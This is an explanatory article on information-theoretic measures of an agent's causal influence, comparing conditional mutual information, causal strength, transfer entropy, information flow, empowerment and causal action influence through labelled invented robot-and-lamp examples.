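# Measuring an agent's causal influence on its environment: conditional mutual information, empowerment and impact measures

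## What it means to measure influence, and the information theory it needs

An agent's causal influence on its environment is the difference its actions make to what happens next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, have tried to measure this influence. Some want to help agents find what they can affect, and others want to stop agents from affecting too much. Many of the measures come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, and are expressed in bits.

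A robot arm can move a cup on a table only when the cup is within reach. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) begins its treatment of influence with this point. Nothing the arm does in the next instant affects a cup at the far end of the table, but nearly everything it does affects a cup whose handle it is gripping. The arm's influence on the cup therefore varies with the situation, and measuring it requires a unit that would work equally well for a door or another robot. Centimetres would not, but bits do because they depend only on probabilities. Suppose the arm tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push the cup or leave it alone. If someone who sees only the cup can afterwards work out which it did, the arm's choice has passed one bit to the cup, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

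### Agents, states and entities

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends on the earlier history only through the present state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A full Markov decision process also has a reward, which the agent tries to maximize, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but one can define influence without either.

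Influence on the state as a whole would not be very informative, since an arm that moves always changes at least its own position. Seitzer and colleagues therefore assume that the state splits into parts,

S = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_N,

with one part for each entity: the arm, the cup, the door. An entity here is any part of the environment with its own state variable, and another agent can be one. Models of this kind go by the name "factored", which *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) credits to work by Boutilier and Poole in 1996. The split matters to the result. If a designer lists cup and saucer as a single entity, an arm that can reach only the saucer counts as influencing both. Seitzer and colleagues take the division as known in advance, which is reasonable in a simulator and much less so for a robot that has only a camera image to go on.

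### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define the arrow through an imagined experiment: X has an arrow to Y if changing X from outside changes the distribution of Y even while the experimenter holds every other variable constant. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. If no hidden variable influences more than one of the nodes, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per node:

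p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. For a single time step of the robot, the nodes are the present states of the entities, the action, and the entities' next states. Arrows run from the present states to the action (this is the policy), and from the action and every present state to every next state. Seitzer and colleagues draw an arrow wherever an interaction is possible, however rare, so the arm's action has an arrow to the cup even when the cup is at the far end of the table. The arrow does not show how strong the influence is. Janzing and colleagues want a measure of strength for a related reason. Anyone who draws a causal graph of a natural system must decide which weak links to leave out, and so needs a way to tell weak arrows from strong ones.

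An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This removes the arrows into A from the graph, replaces the factor for A in the formula with a fixed value, and leaves the other factors unchanged. An intervention can also be random, as when an experimenter replaces the agent's policy with a coin toss.

This gives two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y among cases where A happened to equal a, while P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets A to a. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives about the simplest case in which they differ. X and Y both copy a random variable Z, so they always agree, but setting X by hand does not change Y.

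A correlation can also point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments, where the patients' ages, rescaled, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and on treatment 1 if they are younger than 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the clinic's records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover but nobody on treatment 0 does, because the physicians gave treatment 0 only to people too old to benefit. If the clinic assigned treatments without regard to age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, so anyone who chose by the recorded recovery rates would pick the worse treatment.

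An agent's own data can mislead in the same way, because a policy chooses actions based on the state. If the state includes everything that affects both the action and the outcome, comparing different actions within the same state avoids the problem. A hidden common cause makes this comparison unreliable. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop manager makes unrecorded stocking errors that affect both the day's order and the next day's stock. When the shop is empty and the manager chooses to order nothing, the chance of a full shop the next day is 0.1. If someone forces the manager to order nothing when the shop is empty, the chance is 0.82. *CausalGDP* (2026) adds that an action often has several parts, such as the commands to several joints, and that association cannot separate the effect of one part from the effects of others that vary with it.

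Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, therefore base their measure of influence on interventions. They accept observed data instead only if one can rule out both a common cause of the action and the outcome and an effect of the outcome on the action. A robot is in a better position than a historian or a physician because it can choose some of its actions at random, and a random choice has no cause in common with what happens to the cup.

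### Uncertainty and information in bits

Information theory began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a theory of sending messages over noisy channels. Its basic quantity is the information in an event of probability p, which is log₂(1/p) bits: the less likely the event, the more one learns on hearing that it happened. Entropy is the average of this over all the values a variable can take, and so a measure of how uncertain one is before looking:

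H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Suppose a cup is in one of four places, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. That is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the cup, if one asks about the most likely place first. If the four places were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. If the cup were certain to be in one particular place, the entropy would be zero. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one has seen X.

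The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Its two namesakes introduced it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, for the statistical problem of telling populations apart. The formula is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads three times in four. Then D(P ‖ Q) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. Scarlett (2022), in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #1*, mentions data compression as one use of the divergence. Someone who records tosses of the fair coin with a code designed for the biased one uses, on average, about 0.21 extra bits per toss. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not strictly a distance, because the order matters, and in this example D(Q ‖ P) is about 0.19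 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σₓ,ᵧ p(x,y) log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) )

The right-hand form is also a divergence, between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if X and Y were independent. In an example from Scarlett, X and Y are binary. X is 0 with probability 0.4, and Y is 0 with probability 1/4 when X = 0 and 1/3 when X = 1. The entropy of Y is 0.8813 bits, and it falls to an average of 0.8755 bits once X is known, so the mutual information is only 0.006 bits. Observing X can never increase the uncertainty about Y on average, but a single observation can. In this example, seeing X = 1 raises the uncertainty to 0.918 bits.

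Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it doesn't show which variable acts on which. Tsur and colleagues make the same criticism of statistical measures in general. The direction has to come from a causal graph or an intervention. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so an agent with two possible actions can pass at most one bit per step to anything.

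The last of the four quantities, conditional mutual information (CMI), is mutual information between two variables once one knows a third:

I(X;Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X,Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂( p(x,y | z) / (p(x | z)p(y | z)) )

For an agent, the natural choice is I(A; S′ⱼ | S), with the action A, the next state S′ⱼ of one entity, and the present state S as the thing one already knows. Written as an average divergence it becomes

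I(A; S′ⱼ | S) = average over s and a of D( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) ).

Suppose two observers predict where the cup will be. Both know the present state, but only one knows what the arm is about to do. The CMI is the average divergence between their predictions. If the arm cannot touch the cup, the predictions are identical.

Suppose the cup is within reach half of the time, and the arm pushes with probability 1/2 in every situation. A push moves the cup only if it is within reach. The action therefore carries 1 bit about the cup when it is within reach and 0 bits when it is not, so the CMI is the average, 0.5 bits. Without conditioning on the situation, the cup moves a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Knowing the action leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so I(A; S′ⱼ) is only 0.311 bits. This is lower than the CMI because an observer who sees the cup stay still, without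 knowing where it was, cannot tell whether the arm pushed. Causal action influence, the measure that Seitzer and colleagues derive from CMI, gives a separate value for each situation instead of averaging the 1 bit and the 0 bits.

Conditioning can also lower mutual information. If Z in the example of Tsur and colleagues is a fair coin, the mutual information between the two copies is 1 bit. Conditioning on Z reduces it to zero, which is the correct value because neither copy affects the other.

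### A robot, a button and a lamp

A smaller world than the table will do for most comparisons between measures. It contains a robot, a button and a lamp. The robot is either near the button or far from it, and the lamp is either on or off, so the state has two parts and four possible values. The robot has two actions, press and wait. The lamp then behaves as follows:

| Robot's position | Action | Probability that the lamp flips | Probability that it stays as it is |
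|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Press | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Near | Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Far | Press | 0 | 1 |
| Far | Wait | 0 | 1 |

This example is invented, and its calculations don't come from a published study. In its causal graph, the parents of the lamp's next state are the robot's position, the lamp's current state and the action. No hidden variable affects both the robot's choice of action and the lamp, so within any given state P(lamp′ | s, a) equals P(lamp′ | s, do(a)), and the table gives both.

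### Could affect, does affect, and how much it matters

"How much influence does the robot have over the lamp?" sounds like one question, but it can mean at least three things.

Influence may mean what the robot could affect. A robot beside the button can flip the lamp whether or not it ever does, so its habits don't matter. Janzing and colleagues call this potential influence and identify it with channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing how often to use each input. Empowerment, the measure of Salge and colleagues, is a capacity of this kind.

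The question may instead be about what the robot's behaviour does affect, and then the policy matters. Janzing and colleagues call the mutual information under the actual distribution of inputs the factual influence. They prefer it to capacity, partly because capacity includes the effects of rare inputs, which are difficult to estimate from sparse data. The word "factual" can mislead, because mutual information measures how far variation in the action accounts for variation in the outcome. It is zero if the arm never pushes the cup, and also if the arm pushes the cup off the table every time, since an action that never varies has no entropy. Measuring what difference the arm makes compared with its doing nothing requires adding that comparison separately.

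Finally, the question may be how much the effect matters, which bits do not measure. Scarlett states that information in this sense ignores significance and importance, which are usually too subjective to quantify. The same button has the same influence in bits whether it controls a bedside lamp or a lamp that warns drivers of a train.

One possible repair is to measure information about something that does matter. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the next state with the return, the total reward that follows an action, and measure how many bits of information the action carries about it. They use this to explain why some tasks are hard to learn. When an untrained agent's actions carry almost no information about the return, the agent has nothing to learn from. They point out that adding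 the same constant to every reward gives the agent constant feedback without making the task easier. However, the number of bits depends on how probable the various returns are and not on their size, so an action that decides between a return of 0 and 1 scores the same as one that decides between 0 and 1,000. A designer who wants an agent to avoid harmful side effects, meaning changes that its task did not require, therefore needs another way to specify how much each effect matters.

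## When conditional mutual information does and does not measure causal influence

The CMI between the arm's action and the cup's next state was a sensible measure of the arm's influence because the arm pushed at random. Trained agents rarely act at random, since they respond to what they observe. The more the state determines an agent's action, the less the CMI reflects the action's effect.

CMI doesn't change when its two variables swap places, so

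I(A; S′ | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′) ≤ H(A | S).

The CMI cannot exceed H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. If the policy assigns exactly one action to each state, this uncertainty is zero, so the CMI is zero however strong the action's effect.

Suppose the robot is near its button half of the time, always presses when near and always waits when far. Its presses flip the lamp with probability 0.9, and the lamp never flips otherwise. But anyone who knows the robot's position can already work out its action, so learning the action does not improve their prediction of the lamp. The CMI is 0 bits. (As before, the lamp figures are calculations on an invented example, not published results.)

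The zero would be correct in another room, where the button is dead and a sensor under the floor flips the lamp, with probability 0.9, whenever the robot stands near the button. A robot with the same habits would produce the same records in both rooms, so no quantity calculated from the records alone can be correct for both. The rooms differ only in what would happen if the robot stood near the button and waited, which this robot never does. To get the right answer, one must either make the robot behave differently, as Seitzer and colleagues do by assuming uniformly random actions, or already know how the lamp works.

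### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues assume that knowledge. In their setting the analyst has the causal graph and knows how each variable responds to every combination of its parents, including combinations that never occur. They then propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow, or of a set of arrows:

- Causal Markov condition: if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still fit the joint distribution. (A graph fits if each variable is independent of its non-descendants once one knows its parents.)
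- Mutual information: if the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- Locality: the strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents.
- Quantitative Markov condition: the strength of X → Y is at least the CMI between X and Y given Y's other parents.
- Heredity: if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

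The mutual information postulate rests on the fact that, in a graph with only two variables and one arrow, only the arrow can make X and Y dependent. The quantitative Markov condition extends this reasoning to larger graphs. Given Y's other parents, the arrow is the only remaining source of dependence between X and Y, so its strength should be at least as great as that dependence. Locality excludes irrelevant history, so the strength of the arrow from the robot's action to the lamp should depend only on how often pressing and being near occur together, not on why the robot tends to press when near.

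The measure that Janzing and colleagues propose treats an arrow as a wire carrying the value of X to the mechanism that produces Y. Someone cuts the wire and feeds the open end with random values, drawn from the overall distribution of X but independent of everything else. If Z stands for the other parents of Y, the mechanism now produces

P_cut(y | z) = Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Causal strength is the divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

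C(X → Y) = D(P ‖ P_cut) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂( P(y | x,z) / P_cut(y | z) )

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from a person's decision to their infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The causal strength measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

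In the lamp example, the robot presses half of the time overall, so cutting the wire from the robot to the button means replacing its choice with a fair coin. When the robot is near, the coin flips the lamp with probability 0.45 instead of 0.9. The divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.55) = 0.654 bits.

When the robot is far away, the cut makes no difference and the divergence is zero, so the average is 0.327 bits. In the room with the floor sensor, the same calculation gives zero everywhere, which is correct because the button there does nothing.

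Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength and CMI are related by

C(X → Y) = I(X;Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P_cut(Y | Z) ).

The CMI measures how much worse an observer predicts Y from Z alone than from X and Z together. Predicting from Z alone means averaging over X using P(x′ | z), whereas cutting the arrow means averaging over X using P(x′). The extra term is the divergence between these two averages. It is never negative, and it is zero when X and Z are independent, because P(x′ | z) and P(x′) are the same. By these postulates, CMI is therefore the right measure for an agent whose actions don't depend on the state. For any other agent, it can underestimate the influence but never overestimate it.

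Both terms contribute if the robot is slightly careless, for example if it presses nine times in ten when near and one time in ten when far. In the near state, the CMI is then 0.279 bits and the extra term is 0.396 bits, so the causal strength is 0.675 bits. For the strict robot, the causal strength is 0.654 bits, all from the extra term.

A drawback of causal strength is that its value in one state depends on what the robot does in others. If the strict robot is near the button only one step in ten, it presses a tenth of the time overall. The cut then lowers the flip probability at the button from 0.9 to 0.09, and the causal strength in the near state rises to 2.67 bits, although a choice between two actions can transmit at most one bit. If the robot is near nine steps in ten, the causal strength falls to 0.04 bits, and if it presses at every step, near or far, the causal strength is zero.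 The button and the robot's behaviour near it are the same in every case. The results differ because the calculation compares a press with the robot's average behaviour across all states, and a press differs more from that average when the robot seldom presses.

Estimating causal strength is also difficult. Janzing and colleagues suggest shuffling the recorded values of X, feeding them into a fitted model of Y, and measuring the divergence between the original and the altered samples. In simulations with linear models, the estimates were significantly biased for some arrows. A deterministic agent creates a more basic difficulty, because shuffling produces combinations that the records don't contain. The model would have to predict what the lamp does when the robot is near and waits, but the strict robot's data contain no such case.

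### Copies and exclusive-or gates

Two small examples account for most of the disagreements between measures.

In the copying example, Z is a fair coin, X copies Z, and Y copies X. X determines Y, and by the locality and mutual information postulates the arrow from X to Y has a strength of 1 bit. But the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero, because Z already reveals X.

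The CMI can also understate causal influence when inputs are only partly correlated. Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, analyses an output that copies one of two correlated inputs and ignores the other. By Ay's formula, the CMI between the output and the copied input, given the other input, is 1 bit when the two inputs are independent, 0.469 bits when they agree 90% of the time, and 0.081 bits when they agree 99% of the time, although the copying is perfect in every case. Ay traces the problem to conditioning on information that the mechanism does not use, and proposes grouping all values of the other input that make no difference to the mechanism. Here, all values of the ignored input fall into one group, so there is nothing left to condition on and the measure gives the full 1 bit.

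This repair would not help with the strict robot. A press works only from nearby, so the lamp's mechanism depends on the robot's position. No two states therefore fall into the same group, and Ay's measure equals the ordinary CMI, which is zero. The repair works when the policy relies on information that the mechanism does not use, for example if the robot pressed only on Tuesdays.

The other example uses an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose Y is the XOR of X and Z, which are independent fair coins. X and Y share no mutual information, but given Z, X determines Y, so the CMI is 1 bit. Plain mutual information therefore fails the causal Markov condition. The average causal effect, a common statistical measure, also fails it. This measure is the change in the probability that Y = 1 when someone switches X from 0 to 1, and it is zero here.

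If X instead copies Z, the two inputs always agree and the output is always 0. Because the output never varies, it has zero mutual information with X, whatever one conditions on. The causal strength is still 1 bit, because if the wire from X were cut, half of the time the output would be 1. A good thermostat produces much the same pattern. The heating keeps the room at 20 degrees, but because the temperature doesn't vary, it carries no information about what the heating is doing.

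In the XOR gate with copied inputs, each arrow into the gate has a strength of 1 bit, and so do the two arrows together, so the separate strengths add up to more than the joint strength. With redundant channels, they can add up to less. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that copies one bit onto an odd number of wires and a receiver that takes the majority. Cutting any one wire does not change the receiver's output, so each wire has zero strength, while all of them together carry 1 bit. Adding up the strengths of an agent's separate channels can therefore give the wrong total, and an agent can have influence even when each channel has zero strength.

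### Transfer entropy and information flow

Researchers who study time series, such as recordings from several parts of a brain, often have nothing but observations. Their usual tool is transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). It is the CMI between the past of one series and the present of another, given the second one's own past:

T(X → Y) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y)

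Schreiber introduced transfer entropy to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. Time-lagged mutual information does not make this distinction. In data from a sleeping patient with apnea, the lagged mutual information between heart rate and breath rate was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. Schreiber added that both signals might instead be responding to some external trigger.

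That caveat applies to the robot. If a fresh coin toss determines its position at each step, the transfer entropy from the strict robot's actions to the lamp is 0.758 bits in both the room with the working button and the room with the floor sensor. Schreiber also allows conditioning on a known common cause, but conditioning on the robot's position reduces the transfer entropy to zero in both rooms.

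The best-known counterexample is in Ay and Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006). Two processes start in opposite states and each copies the other's last state, so both alternate between 0 and 1. Each process's own past is enough to predict it, so the transfer entropy is zero, although each new value comes from the other process. If each process instead inverted its own last state and ignored the other, the observations would be identical.

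Janzing and colleagues concede that this example is somewhat unfair, since no amount of observation could tell the two cases apart. They therefore let each process copy the other correctly with probability 1 − ε. The two cases now produce different data, but transfer entropy still moves in the wrong direction. By their formulas, when copying improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, transfer entropy falls from 0.211 to 0.060 bits while causal strength rises from 0.531 to 0.919 bits. They make the same objection to directed information, a relative of transfer entropy for whole sequences, because it too conditions on the entire past of Y. Tsur and colleagues show that directed information does correctly leave out the information that flows back from earlier outputs into later inputs. In a system with feedback, this information equals the average gap between observing a sequence of inputs and setting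 it by intervention.

Transfer entropy can also overstate influence. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) consider a series Y whose next value is the XOR of its own last value and a coin toss X. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. But neither X nor Y's past alone gives any information about Y's next value. Only the two together determine it, so nothing justifies assigning the whole bit to X. They argue that the underlying mistake is to treat conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on Z removes the information that X and Z both carry about Y, but it adds the information that only their combination carries. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series improves predictions of another, and object only to calling this a flow. The objection also applies to the robot. Its press flips the lamp only from nearby, so part of the CMI attributed to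 the action belongs to action and position jointly.

Ay and Polani's own measure, information flow, replaces observation with intervention. They compare it to tracing a river by adding dye: one injects variation that could not have come from anywhere else and looks for it downstream. The formula is that of CMI with interventions in place of observations:

I(X → Y | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x | do(z)) p(y | do(x,z)) log₂( p(y | do(x,z)) / Σₓ′ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′,z)) )

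Z may be empty, in which case one sets only X. Blocking a channel can increase information flow. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two nodes copy a coin toss and pass it on to an XOR gate. The flow from the coin to the gate's output is zero, but holding one of the copies at a constant value raises it to 1 bit.

Information flow distinguishes the two alternating processes correctly, but Janzing and colleagues find it unsatisfactory for measuring a single arrow from X to Y, whether or not one also sets a third variable Z. Suppose Z is a fair coin, X is a very unreliable copy of Z, and Y is the XOR of X and Z. If one sets only X, Y remains a fair coin and the flow is zero, although the CMI is close to 1 bit, which violates the quantitative Markov condition. If one sets Z as well, the result depends on whether Z causes X or X causes Z, even when the joint distribution is the same, which violates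 locality. And if X is a perfect copy of Z, setting Z also determines X, so the flow is zero again.

The strict robot has the same problem, because placing it near the button makes it press. The table gives the values for the strict and the careless robot, averaged over states, assuming the lamp is on half the time wherever the robot is.

| Measure of the action's influence on the lamp (bits) | Strict robot | Careless robot |
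|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information, given the state | 0 | 0.140 |
| Information flow, setting only the action | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, setting the state as well | 0 | 0.140 |
| Causal strength | 0.327 | 0.337 |

Mutual information is zero for both robots because a flip turns the lamp on as often as off. Only causal strength is above zero for both, and it is nearly the same for each, which seems right because the robots behave almost identically.

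### Which question a measure answers

This supports using causal strength only if one accepts the postulates, and Janzing and colleagues do not require every reasonable measure to satisfy them. They say the right way to quantify influence may depend strongly on the purpose.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, object that neither information flow nor causal strength corresponds to a causal question that can be stated plainly. Their example of such a question is "What is the effect of winning the lottery on spending?" Winners obviously spend far more. Mutual information instead measures the lottery's effect on spending across the whole population, which is close to zero because hardly anybody wins. If one player in ten million wins, the entropy of winning is about 0.0000025 bits, and the mutual information cannot exceed that.

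They propose to measure the effect of a particular value x instead:

D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σₓ′ p(x′) P(Y | do(x′)) )

This quantity measures how different Y would be if someone forced X to be x, compared with letting X take its natural course. For a one-in-ten-million lottery win, it can reach about 23 bits. Its average over all values of X equals Ay and Polani's information flow, which gives that older measure a clear interpretation. In a graph of three variables, the average of a version that also holds the third variable fixed equals causal strength. The 0.654 bits for the lamp therefore measure how different the lamp's next state is, with the robot near the button, if the robot presses it rather than acting according to its overall habits.

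Schamberg and colleagues also show that causal strength cannot measure total effect. Doctors have suspected that a contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would make no difference to the risk. By the heredity postulate, however, the set of all the arrows involved must have positive strength if any one of them does. For an agent with side effects, the choice between total effect and causal strength depends on what one wants to know. A robot that opens a window and turns up the heating may leave the room's temperature unchanged. Total effect is the suitable measure if one cares about the temperature, and causal strength if one cares about the two interventions that kept it there.

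In later work, Janzing is less committed to a single measure. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* that there are good reasons for several notions of influence to coexist. For instance, they distinguish the delay a train adds from the delay it passes on from an earlier train. Causal strength deliberately ignores this difference, because locality means that the measure cannot depend on where X got its value.

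### Factual and potential influence

The lottery also shows that factual and potential influence can differ greatly. The mutual information is tiny because wins are rare, but the channel capacity could be close to 1 bit because it includes the case where half of the players win.

The same gap appears for a robot that stands at the button and presses it at random, once in a hundred steps. The mutual information between its action and the lamp is 0.069 bits. The capacity is 0.763 bits, and it would be the same if the robot never pressed the button. There is no confounding and CMI equals causal strength, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of distribution for the action, not from the failures of CMI described above. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes et al., 2023) makes that choice part of its definition, so anyone who wants to know how much control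 X gives over Y must first specify how often they intend to set X to each of its values.

Janzing and colleagues point out that the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. They also argue that mutual information better reflects how much frequently observed changes in X influence Y. The 2021 paper adds an example in which potential influence seems irrelevant as well as hard to estimate. The driver of a bank's money transporter could steal the money, and so has a large potential influence on the bank's revenue, but an economist explaining the revenue would leave the driver out unless such thefts happened with significant probability.

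The preference for factual influence suits someone explaining existing data. It suits less well someone working out what an agent might do next, such as a bank's head of security, who would not leave the driver out. Sparse data is also less of a problem when the agent can safely try its rare actions. Salge and colleagues want to know how much an agent could do from its current state, so they define empowerment without reference to the agent's actual behaviour.

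## Causal action influence: what an agent can affect in a given situation

Causal action influence (CAI) also sets the agent's actual habits aside, but it is easier to compute than empowerment because it fixes the distribution of actions in advance. Seitzer and colleagues designed it to show whether, at a given moment, a robot's next action can make any difference to a particular object. For entity j in state s, it is

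C^j(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = average over a of D( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) ).

This is the CMI without its last step, the averaging over states.

### When an agent is in control

The ordinary causal graph of a time step has an arrow from the action to every entity the agent could ever affect. Seitzer and colleagues derive a local causal graph from it by fixing the present state at s and deleting arrows until every remaining one is active. An arrow from X to Y is active in s if Y still depends on X once Y's other parents are known. In the lamp example, the local graph has an arrow from the action to the lamp only when the robot is near the button.

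An agent is in control of entity j in state s if the local graph contains an arrow from A to S′ⱼ under every policy that gives each available action a positive probability (a policy with full support). Two propositions make it unnecessary to check all these policies one by one, which would be impossible.

The first is that the arrow exists exactly when A and S′ⱼ are dependent given S = s. The present state affects both the action and the entity's next state, but fixing it at s removes that source of dependence. Seitzer and colleagues allow only one kind of effect within a time step, that of the state on the action, so any remaining dependence must come from the direct arrow. Conversely, any arrow left after the thinning marks a dependence, because the thinning removes every arrow that doesn't.

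The second proposition extends the result from one policy to the rest. If the action and the entity's next state are dependent under some policy, then at least two actions lead to different predictions for the entity. Every full-support policy sometimes takes both actions, so the dependence appears under all of them. If there is no dependence under a full-support policy, then all actions lead to the same prediction. There is then no dependence under any other policy either, because changing how the agent chooses actions does not change how the entity responds to them.

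A positive CMI under any policy therefore shows that an agent is in control, but a CMI of zero rules out control only if the policy has full support. The strict robot never waits near the button, so its CMI of zero there doesn't show whether it is in control of the lamp. The careless robot's CMI of 0.279 bits in the same situation shows that both robots are in control of it.

### Why the actions are uniform

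Any full-support policy works equally well for this purpose, so Seitzer and colleagues choose the uniform distribution over actions. This is convenient for an agent that learns from stored experience, which usually comes from a mixture of older policies that nobody can now sample from or evaluate. It also connects CAI with the causal strength of Janzing and colleagues, which equals the CMI when actions do not depend on the state. Seitzer and colleagues prove that the causal strength of the arrow from A to S′ⱼ is then the average of C^j(s) over states, so they describe CAI as a pointwise version of causal strength.

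When the robot is near the button and chooses its action uniformly, an observer who doesn't know the action expects the lamp to flip with probability 0.45. The two divergences and their average are:

- Press: 0.654 bits, as in the calculation of causal strength
- Wait: log₂(1/0.55) = 0.862 bits
- CAI: (0.654 + 0.862)/2 = 0.758 bits

When the robot is far away, both actions lead to the same prediction and the CAI is 0 bits. (These and the other lamp figures are again calculations on the invented example.)

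Fixing the distribution removes the main drawback of causal strength, whose value at the button ranged from 0.04 to 2.67 bits depending on how often the strict robot was there. The CAI is 0.758 bits in each of those cases. It is also correctly zero in the room with the dead button and the floor sensor.

The propositions only establish whether the influence is zero. Its size still depends on the distribution of actions. If a designer gave the robot eight more actions that do nothing to the button, a robot choosing uniformly among the ten would press it only a tenth of the time, and the CAI at the button would fall from 0.758 to 0.390 bits, even though the robot's power over the lamp would not change. CAI can therefore mislead when used to compare two robots with different sets of actions, and is safer for comparing two situations of the same robot.

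### The but-for test

The definition of control depends on what it means for an action to cause an outcome. People usually judge this by asking what would normally have happened without the action. Seitzer and colleagues find this comparison hard to program because what is normal depends on how everyone else in the environment behaves, and because some agents have no action that amounts to doing nothing. They therefore start from the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action.

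They acknowledge the odd result that when an agent can influence an object, the but-for test counts every available action as a cause of what happens to the object. Suppose a robot arm is beside an object and moves away from it. The object stays where it is, but it would have moved if the arm had pushed it, so the test counts the arm's retreat as a cause of the object's position. CAI can therefore show that an agent has influence in a situation, but not which of its actions made a difference.

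Each action's term in the average is a divergence that measures how far the prediction given that action differs from the prediction when the action is unknown. These terms are a poor measure of a single action's influence. In the lamp example, the term is 0.862 bits for waiting and 0.654 bits for pressing. Waiting scores higher even though it changes nothing, because it rules out a flip completely, while pressing leaves some doubt.

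Whether this matters depends on what CAI is used for. A robot looking for good places to experiment needs to know that it is beside the button, and what it does there is irrelevant. But CAI can't show what the robot has done to the lamp, because a robot that stands at the button all day without touching it scores 0.758 bits at every step, the same as one that presses it continually.

### Estimating influence from experience

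The lamp has a known table of probabilities, but a robot usually has to learn how objects respond. If the state is continuous, it will hardly ever visit exactly the same state twice, so it cannot simply count outcomes. Seitzer and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict them, and then calculate as follows:

1. The network receives a state and an action and produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for the entity's next state, which together define a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Training minimizes the average of (s′ⱼ − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ² over recorded transitions. This penalizes errors, especially where the network gave a small variance, and it also penalizes variances that are larger than necessary.
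2. For a state s of interest, the program draws K actions a₁, …, a_K from the uniform distribution. The network predicts the outcome of each one. The robot does not carry any of them out.
3. The program averages the K predicted distributions. This mixture stands for what an observer would predict without knowing the action.
4. It calculates the divergence of each prediction from the mixture and takes the average.

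In symbols, the estimate is

Ĉ^j(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D( p(s′ⱼ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(s′ⱼ | s, aₖ) ).

If a cup is out of the arm's reach, the K predictions for it should be identical, so the estimate should be zero. If the arm is gripping the cup, the predictions should spread out in different directions.

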